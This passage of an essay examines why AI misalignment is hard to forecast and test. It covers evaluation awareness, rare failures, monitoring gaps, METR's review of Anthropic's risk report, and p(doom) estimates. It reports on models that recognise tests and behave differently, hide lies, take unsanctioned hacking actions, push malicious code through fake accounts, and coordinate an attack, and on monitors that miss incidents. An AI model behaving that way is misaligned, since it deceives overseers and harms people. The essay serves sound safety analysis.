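Some of these surprises are now better understood. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is a predictable result of the training data. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded the activity in its middle layers as it processed the bad training examples and 822 other prompts, then used these recordings to measure each prompt's distance from the training data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of models and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. For models without the fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

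When Li and colleagues changed the form of the training data but kept its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by about half on average. Most of the questions researchers use to test for misalignment look like requests for advice, so training data written as advice resembles them more closely.

Li and colleagues think their results count against a popular explanation, in which the model adopts an "evil persona" that then governs everything it does. A model that was only told to act evil showed no such relationship with distance. They also tested a proposed repair that removes a pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment. When they took the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned, so a repair that works on one model can harm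 another.

Their method ranks prompts by how badly a given set of training data will affect them, so it needs both the data and a list of prompts. It can't warn about a situation that nobody put on the list. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether the same data could produce a better-behaved model that had learned its narrow task equally well, and found no strong example. This suggests that the data and the starting model largely determine the outcome, even when people can't tell how.

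Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt at prediction in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets, 32 in all, and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Forecasters predicted whether a given dataset would make a given failure significantly more common in a given model. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, where guessing would score 50 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

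A purpose-built system was right 69.7 per cent of the time. An AI model reads the training data and rates how strongly it encourages each kind of failure, and a simple formula combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model was to it before training. The system was tested on stronger models than those used to fit the formula, which is the situation a developer faces with a next-generation model. But it predicted only answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used its ratings to remove suspect examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but not clearly better in open-ended conversations. The work also covers only fine-tuning on examples. The habits behind the OpenAI incident developed in reinforcement learning, where much of what the model learns from is its own attempts, which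 nobody can read in advance.

Developers can do more about a failure once they have a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. The agents found methods that worked for all ten. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. If a model had deceived people in 40 per cent of test cases, the agents' methods would reduce that to 6 per cent, and the human researchers' methods to 32 per cent. The agents' best methods also worked on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

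This helps with any failure that has a benchmark, and it should get easier as agents improve. It helps less with the first appearance of a new failure, because the agents improved the models by repeatedly testing them on the failure they were trying to fix. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

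## Why tests of a finished model leave doubt

Once training is over, a company can run its model and watch what it does instead of having to forecast it. These tests are useful, but a test that finds no problems is much harder to interpret for an AI model than for a car. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI testing worked as well as car testing. Engineers crash a few test cars, drivers try the new design on quiet roads, and the results are a good guide to what will happen in traffic. If a fault gets through, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall.

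### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent trials and its model behaves well in all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. That value of p is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate (for n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n). If people use the model 100 million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the company would need about 300 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

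Most failures in a chatbot do little harm, so the bound matters most for severe misconduct. Tests for severe misconduct tend to be long and expensive, so evaluators can run fewer of them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so the problem was common enough to see. If all 43 runs had been clean, the true rate of such actions could still have been almost 7 per cent.

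The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real use involves situations missing from the tests, such as very long jobs alongside many other agents, and the model fails in 1 per cent of those. It would fail 10,000 times a day, yet the company could run a billion of its usual trials without seeing a failure. Failures are also not always independent. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and testing agents one at a time does not reliably predict what they will do together.

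### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that people are probably testing it. Such a model might behave better in the test than it would in use. It might also score badly on purpose, or behave worse if it takes the setting for a simulation where nothing has consequences.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several such figures from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. These figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without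 writing that down.

Researchers can also show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. They usually score the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

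Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts, including tests that companies had used in recent system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Scores for recognising tests ranged across 12 models from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open models recognise tests better than smaller ones. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those Li and colleagues highlight, and may well be better at recognising tests.

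The scores are sensitive to the choice of questions and transcripts, though. Li and colleagues found that choosing questions to suit each model could raise its score by up to 0.08. Every model they compared also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so an unbalanced set of transcripts can distort the ranking. The scores also measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The model might never consider the question while it is working, or might not act on its conclusion.

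A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when it is nearly perfect. Suppose a model misbehaves in one case in 1,000 when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in one test in 5,000, and testers should see about two cases in 10,000 trials. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, the rate drops to one in a million, and they will almost certainly see none.

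*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that AI is approaching that second situation. The researcher expects that models will read the safety rules and the code they run in, and will have a good idea of how much freedom they have. When testers stage tempting opportunities to misbehave, the models will recognise them as tests. Scores on alignment tests will rise as they do on every other benchmark, whether or not the models' aims have improved. The researcher suspects that today's models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour can count as evidence, and concludes that slowing development alone would not limit the long-term risk enough.

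Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would probably pass too. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 10 per cent, and an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass half the time, a pass should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent, but if it would pass 99 per cent of the time, the estimate should stay at about 10 per cent.

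This is a good argument against relying on clean test results, but it doesn't show that models are misaligned, because a well-behaved model would recognise tests just as easily. The researcher's case for misalignment relies on the misconduct that models have already shown.

In the AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models did much less of this when Anthropic and AISI later tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Either could produce the same improvement in scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the training helped.

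Bad behaviour in a test is still informative if the model thought it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems right, because a model that behaves badly whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated will do real damage when that belief is wrong.

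### Situations that no test can reproduce

Some of the most important situations are too dangerous to create for a test. Researchers cannot safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take power, because the test itself would cause a disaster if the system took it. They can fake one, but the result means little unless the system believes the opportunity is real.

Karnofsky compares this problem to *King Lear*. Lear asks his daughters how much they love him just before he divides his kingdom, and two of them flatter him until he has handed over his power. Karnofsky's other example is Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators discovered this by testing cars on the road and working out how the software recognised a test. Testers have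 no similar real-world test for whether an AI would attempt a takeover, and a large neural network is much harder to understand than an engine's software.

Karnofsky also gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while officials were catching his rivals, because he was better at hiding his drug use. Similarly, if a new training method halves the number of lies that testers catch, the model may have learned to lie less, to hide its lies better, or to lie only where nobody is likely to check. Karnofsky thinks the last outcome could still be useful if checks were frequent.

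He also compared studying the AI of 2022 to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice, because those models were too weak to show the kinds of deception that worried him. He expected that problem to be temporary, and he has largely been right. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus experiment, for example, produced serious misconduct in a model as large as the company's commercial ones. The problem remains for systems far beyond human ability, and Karnofsky likens preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

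Ajeya Cotra's analogy, which Karnofsky borrows, combines several of these worries. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using interviews and work trials the child designs. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the money, and all of them understand the interviews better than the child does.

MIRI draws the harshest conclusion, that the first real trial of a superintelligence has to succeed because a failure could leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Car makers can recover from a design that fails in one situation out of ten by finding the fault and fixing it. But if lessons from weaker systems failed to carry over to a superintelligence one time in ten, there would be a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

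People may also have little time to practise on systems just below that level. MIRI points out that within about a year, AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go is a single game with a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing itself at enormous speed. General abilities have improved much less evenly. The argument also depends on a fairly sharp line between systems that could overpower people and systems that couldn't. A system able to take over a company but not a country would give people a partial test, and they could learn from its failure, unless it waited until it was more capable.

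### Dangers that nobody thought to test for

Whoever writes a test has to choose a situation and decide what counts as a bad result. Before July 2026, a company could have tested every agent for hacking, lying and cheating without learning that a thousand of them would organise themselves on a message board.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment poses little risk. The argument depends partly on the claim that the company has considered the relevant threats well enough, because harmless test results prove little if the tests missed the real danger. No test can confirm that claim. The report lists as limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

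Tests can miss some forms of a known danger. Mowshowitz, for example, doubts that Anthropic's biology tests would catch a step change in capability in advance. A good test could detect an improvement already present in the finished model before release. But if someone later found a way around the weaknesses that had kept the model below the threshold, the company would have released it based on a result that no longer applied.

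### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No single test can settle whether a model is safe, so companies combine many kinds of evidence into a written argument. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

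In its August argument, Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also thinks they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. For this it cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training and its alignment tests. If the models did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

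METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

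The agreement is only weak independent confirmation. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The criticisms are more persuasive because they were published despite these terms.

METR thinks the risk is low because capability is still limited. That reason should worry people more than the rating reassures them, because each new model weakens this protection. Capability is also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had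 to base that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

METR (2026) raised a related concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the possibility that evaluation awareness had weakened the company's alignment tests. If limited capability stops being a good reason for reassurance, the case for safety will have to rest much more on those tests.

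### Reading a model's internal states

One response is to look inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the probe at the best layer could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Such a probe could reveal that a model has recognised a test even when the model doesn't say so.

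Researchers can also change the activity they find. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal pattern associated with evaluation awareness changed how models behaved in safety tests. This gives testers some idea of how a model would act if it did not think it was being tested, which they could not learn from any amount of ordinary testing.

However, an AUROC of 0.7 means that the probe ranks three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Altering a model's activity also makes it slightly different from the model that the company will release. A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. Detecting that a model has recognised a test doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised it, and nobody has a dependable way to read a model's long-term aims from its weights.

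Written reasoning is easier to read. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The AISI experiments suggest one difficulty. If a model writes that its targets are simulated, the monitor might accept this as an excuse.

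### Watching a model during training and in use

Testing throughout training lets developers examine a model while it is still bad at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluations in far fewer tests early in its training than at the end, so its early behaviour was probably easier to trust. Boaz Barak wants developers to monitor models during training for much the same reason. But a half-trained model differs from the finished one, and a bad habit may develop only in the last weeks. Developers also have to track the most serious misconduct separately, because a steady overall rate can hide a rise in it, as happened in the training run that OpenAI reviewed.

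Monitoring a released model avoids two of the main problems with tests, because the situations are real and there are far more of them. A failure that happens once in 10 million uses would probably never appear in 10,000 trials, but would happen about ten times a day in a product with 100 million daily uses. But monitoring may detect the harm only after it has happened, and only if the monitor recognises it.

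Anthropic's search for past break-ins shows how easily monitoring can miss something. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic discovered the gap in August and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as severe. This is considerable reassurance about one kind of incident, provided that Claude can reliably judge its own behavior.

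A monitoring system can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months. When a safeguard raises no alarm, there may be nothing to detect, or the safeguard may not be working, so companies need to check their monitors as well as their models.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

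Someone has to interpret the results of all these methods, and a company has an interest in the milder interpretation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming its models' break-ins on faulty test settings rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the matter better.

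Outside assessors have slowly gained more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Anthropic went further on October 15, according to the journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. It also gave up the right to veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR can disclose any redactions and say whether a conclusion depended on the missing material.

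Outsiders can help a company find problems even before they publish. Assembling transcripts to share with METR made Anthropic look again at its evidence, and it found the gap in its first scan and, as a result, the fourth break-in.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and lacks independence. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, given how severely METR criticised the August report a month later.

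The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the state, and the bank can't take them away. METR can only report what it finds. It can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and it has access only as long as Anthropic consents.

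## Estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened

When outside assessors report that tests leave doubt about a model, someone still has to judge how dangerous it might be. Many researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates from effectively zero to 99.9 per cent.

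### Why the usual methods fail

A forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, a tested model or expert judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these can justify a probability of human extinction from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by a fifth, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligence and whether they would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal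 points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths to show a trend, and that they would reflect today's technology rather than the systems people worry about.

Scientists can use a tested model to estimate the probability of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, even though nobody has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI. Some forecasters have estimated when computers will perform as many calculations as a human brain, but even if their date is correct, we still would not know whether people could control the result.

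That leaves judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

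A more careful judge could catch the second forecaster much sooner by looking only at the events that forecaster rated at 1 per cent. If those events' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent, about 10 in 2,000 would happen instead of the expected 20. But nobody has a record of 2,000 forecasts about anything resembling an AI takeover. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

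### Carlsmith's six premises

Some forecasters split the disaster into steps to make their judgement more disciplined. The best-known attempt is philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would do for them. He can multiply the probabilities below because each is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

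| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
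| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had the most difficulty with the third premise. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. But a developer only needs the system to behave well in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many failures. For the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the defeat of humanity.

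In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. AI progress since 2021 has also made his first two premises look much more likely. Setting both to 100 per cent and leaving the other four unchanged would give about 10 per cent.

The estimate is sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

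Critics of this method, including Yudkowsky, argue that it tends to underestimate the risk. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. They may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. A world that has already suffered $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI is probably one where alignment is hard and institutions respond badly, which makes the next premise more likely. Small errors also compound: raising Carlsmith's first five figures by ten points each and the last to 100 per cent gives almost 13 per cent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise.

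Carlsmith also saw reasons to think his estimate might be too high. He felt that he was describing "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he talked to about the subject were already worried about it. He also recast the argument with three premises (65, 35 and 20 per cent) and again got about 5 per cent, but he admits that this wasn't much of a check, because he was used to thinking with the original six.

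Another objection is that an average can be much higher than the risk probably is. Suppose someone finds ten sets of assumptions equally plausible. Nine imply a 1 per cent risk and one implies 40 per cent. The average is 4.9 per cent, although the risk is probably only 1 per cent. Bates makes this kind of argument in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. This shows how valuable it would be to find out which assumptions are right. But someone who has to decide before finding out should still use the average, because the one bad case in ten accounts for most of the danger.

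### What surveys and tournaments have found

AI Impacts conducted the largest survey, questioning 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean answer was 16.2 per cent, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

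The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned fewer people in more depth. Its 2022 tournament gave 80 superforecasters and 89 experts several months to try to persuade one another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people the institute chose because they disagreed. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's newest figures, from a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Respondents were told to assume first that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, and then that it would be rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

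| Survey | Outcome caused by AI | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |
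| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Some of these differences come from the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 12 and 2.13 per cent figures are for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which people should think more likely than extinction. Wording can matter even when two questions seem nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two ways of asking researchers when AI will be able to do human work, one about the full automation of labour and the other about machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median dates differed by more than 69 years.

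The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5 per cent. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event, and they may also be more likely to answer a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among researchers, many of whom entered the field because they believed AI could change the world. The sceptical superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by even more than the experts did, which weakens their forecasts, because someone who thinks powerful AI is far away will see less danger from it this century.

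Few people changed their minds during the tournament's months of argument, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. So unfamiliarity with the other side's case can't explain the gap between 20 and 0.12 per cent in the adversarial collaboration.

The June panel is more informative about what people think the risk depends on. The median expert gave a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.08 per cent if progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a very large one. Most of the panel expected at least one such smaller disaster. Experts gave a 62 per cent chance, and superforecasters 70 per cent,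 that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

### Individual estimates from 2026

The most alarming recent estimates come from people who know the technology well. In October, Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, though *Media Monitor* reports that he does not claim precision. In September, Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

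Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions on Earth, as humans do today. In that scenario, anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

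A week later, Paul Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 per cent if companies race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He also sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to the interview page, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

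These estimates are hard to compare because Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, Christiano's is for a takeover within one year, and Irving's has no deadline. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to just under 10 per cent over a decade, so Christiano's yearly figure is roughly ten times the rate that would produce Hubinger's minimum. But a takeover could leave people alive, and Hubinger gave only a lower limit.

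None of the three has published a calculation that others could check, so the numbers are opinions. They still carry some information because all three know the field from the inside. It would be reassuring if people in such positions generally thought the risk negligible, but they plainly don't. However, any estimate of extinction risk also depends on how governments would respond to a crisis, and knowing how models work does not make someone an expert on that.

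### What to do with a calculation that may be wrong

A careful analysis can produce a tiny probability and still leave a larger risk, because the analysis may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means the analysis is sound. The analysis gives P(X|A), the probability of disaster *if* the analysis is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if it isn't.

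Suppose engineers calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The calculated risk contributes about 0.000001 to the total, and the possibility of error adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. The total is about 1 in 100,000, roughly ten times the calculated risk, and about 90 per cent of it comes from the possibility of error.

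A 1 in 1,000 chance that a scientific paper contains a serious error is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety study for a particle accelerator in the United States, which estimated the risk of it destroying the Earth in one particular way at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each of the study's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

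The accelerator's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would observe a history of survival even if such collisions had destroyed most planets. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem. They corrected for it and found that the risk was still extremely low.

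A risk estimate is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in Europe for using three arguments, each of which would support the conclusion even if the previous ones failed.

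The chance of an error, and the risk if there is one, are both guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. But even very rough guesses are enough to show that a one-in-a-billion result should not be taken at face value.

The formula can lower a high estimate of risk as well as raise a low one. Suppose an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of disaster, but has a 30 per cent chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 5 per cent. The overall risk is then 64.5 per cent. Applying the formula to a forecaster's overall judgement would be a mistake, however, because that judgement should already allow for error.

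### Two nuclear calculations

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the reaction sustained itself, it would spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reaction could supply it, so any burning would die out. American scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

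On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had treated lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, as practically inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7, producing extra fuel for the reaction. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

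The designers understood nuclear physics very well, had run many earlier tests and knew the stakes were high. Their calculation failed because their model left out a reaction, which rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed. The two calculations would have looked similarly trustworthy to people inside the programme.

The two cases show the value of a wide safety margin, though they are too few to establish how often such calculations fail. A calculation that the atmosphere is safe can contain a large error and still reach the right conclusion if the error is smaller than the margin. AI developers can't calculate such a margin because they have no equation for how a model's behaviour changes with its capability.

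### Nielsen's three persuasion paradoxes

Better arguments might narrow the range of estimates, but *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) gives three reasons why a decisive argument is hard to produce. Nielsen calls them persuasion paradoxes.

The most convincing argument that extinction is a real risk would be a detailed, workable plan for causing it, but publishing such a plan would create the danger it described. Responsible people therefore stay vague. Nielsen recalls an investor who complained that pessimists never give a convincing account of how things would go wrong. Nielsen sympathises with the complaint but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

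A strong enough argument would also lead people to prevent the disaster. If someone in the early 1940s had proved that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. The forecast would then have failed to come true because it was persuasive. This makes it even harder to judge forecasters by their records, since a false alarm and a successful warning can look the same afterwards.

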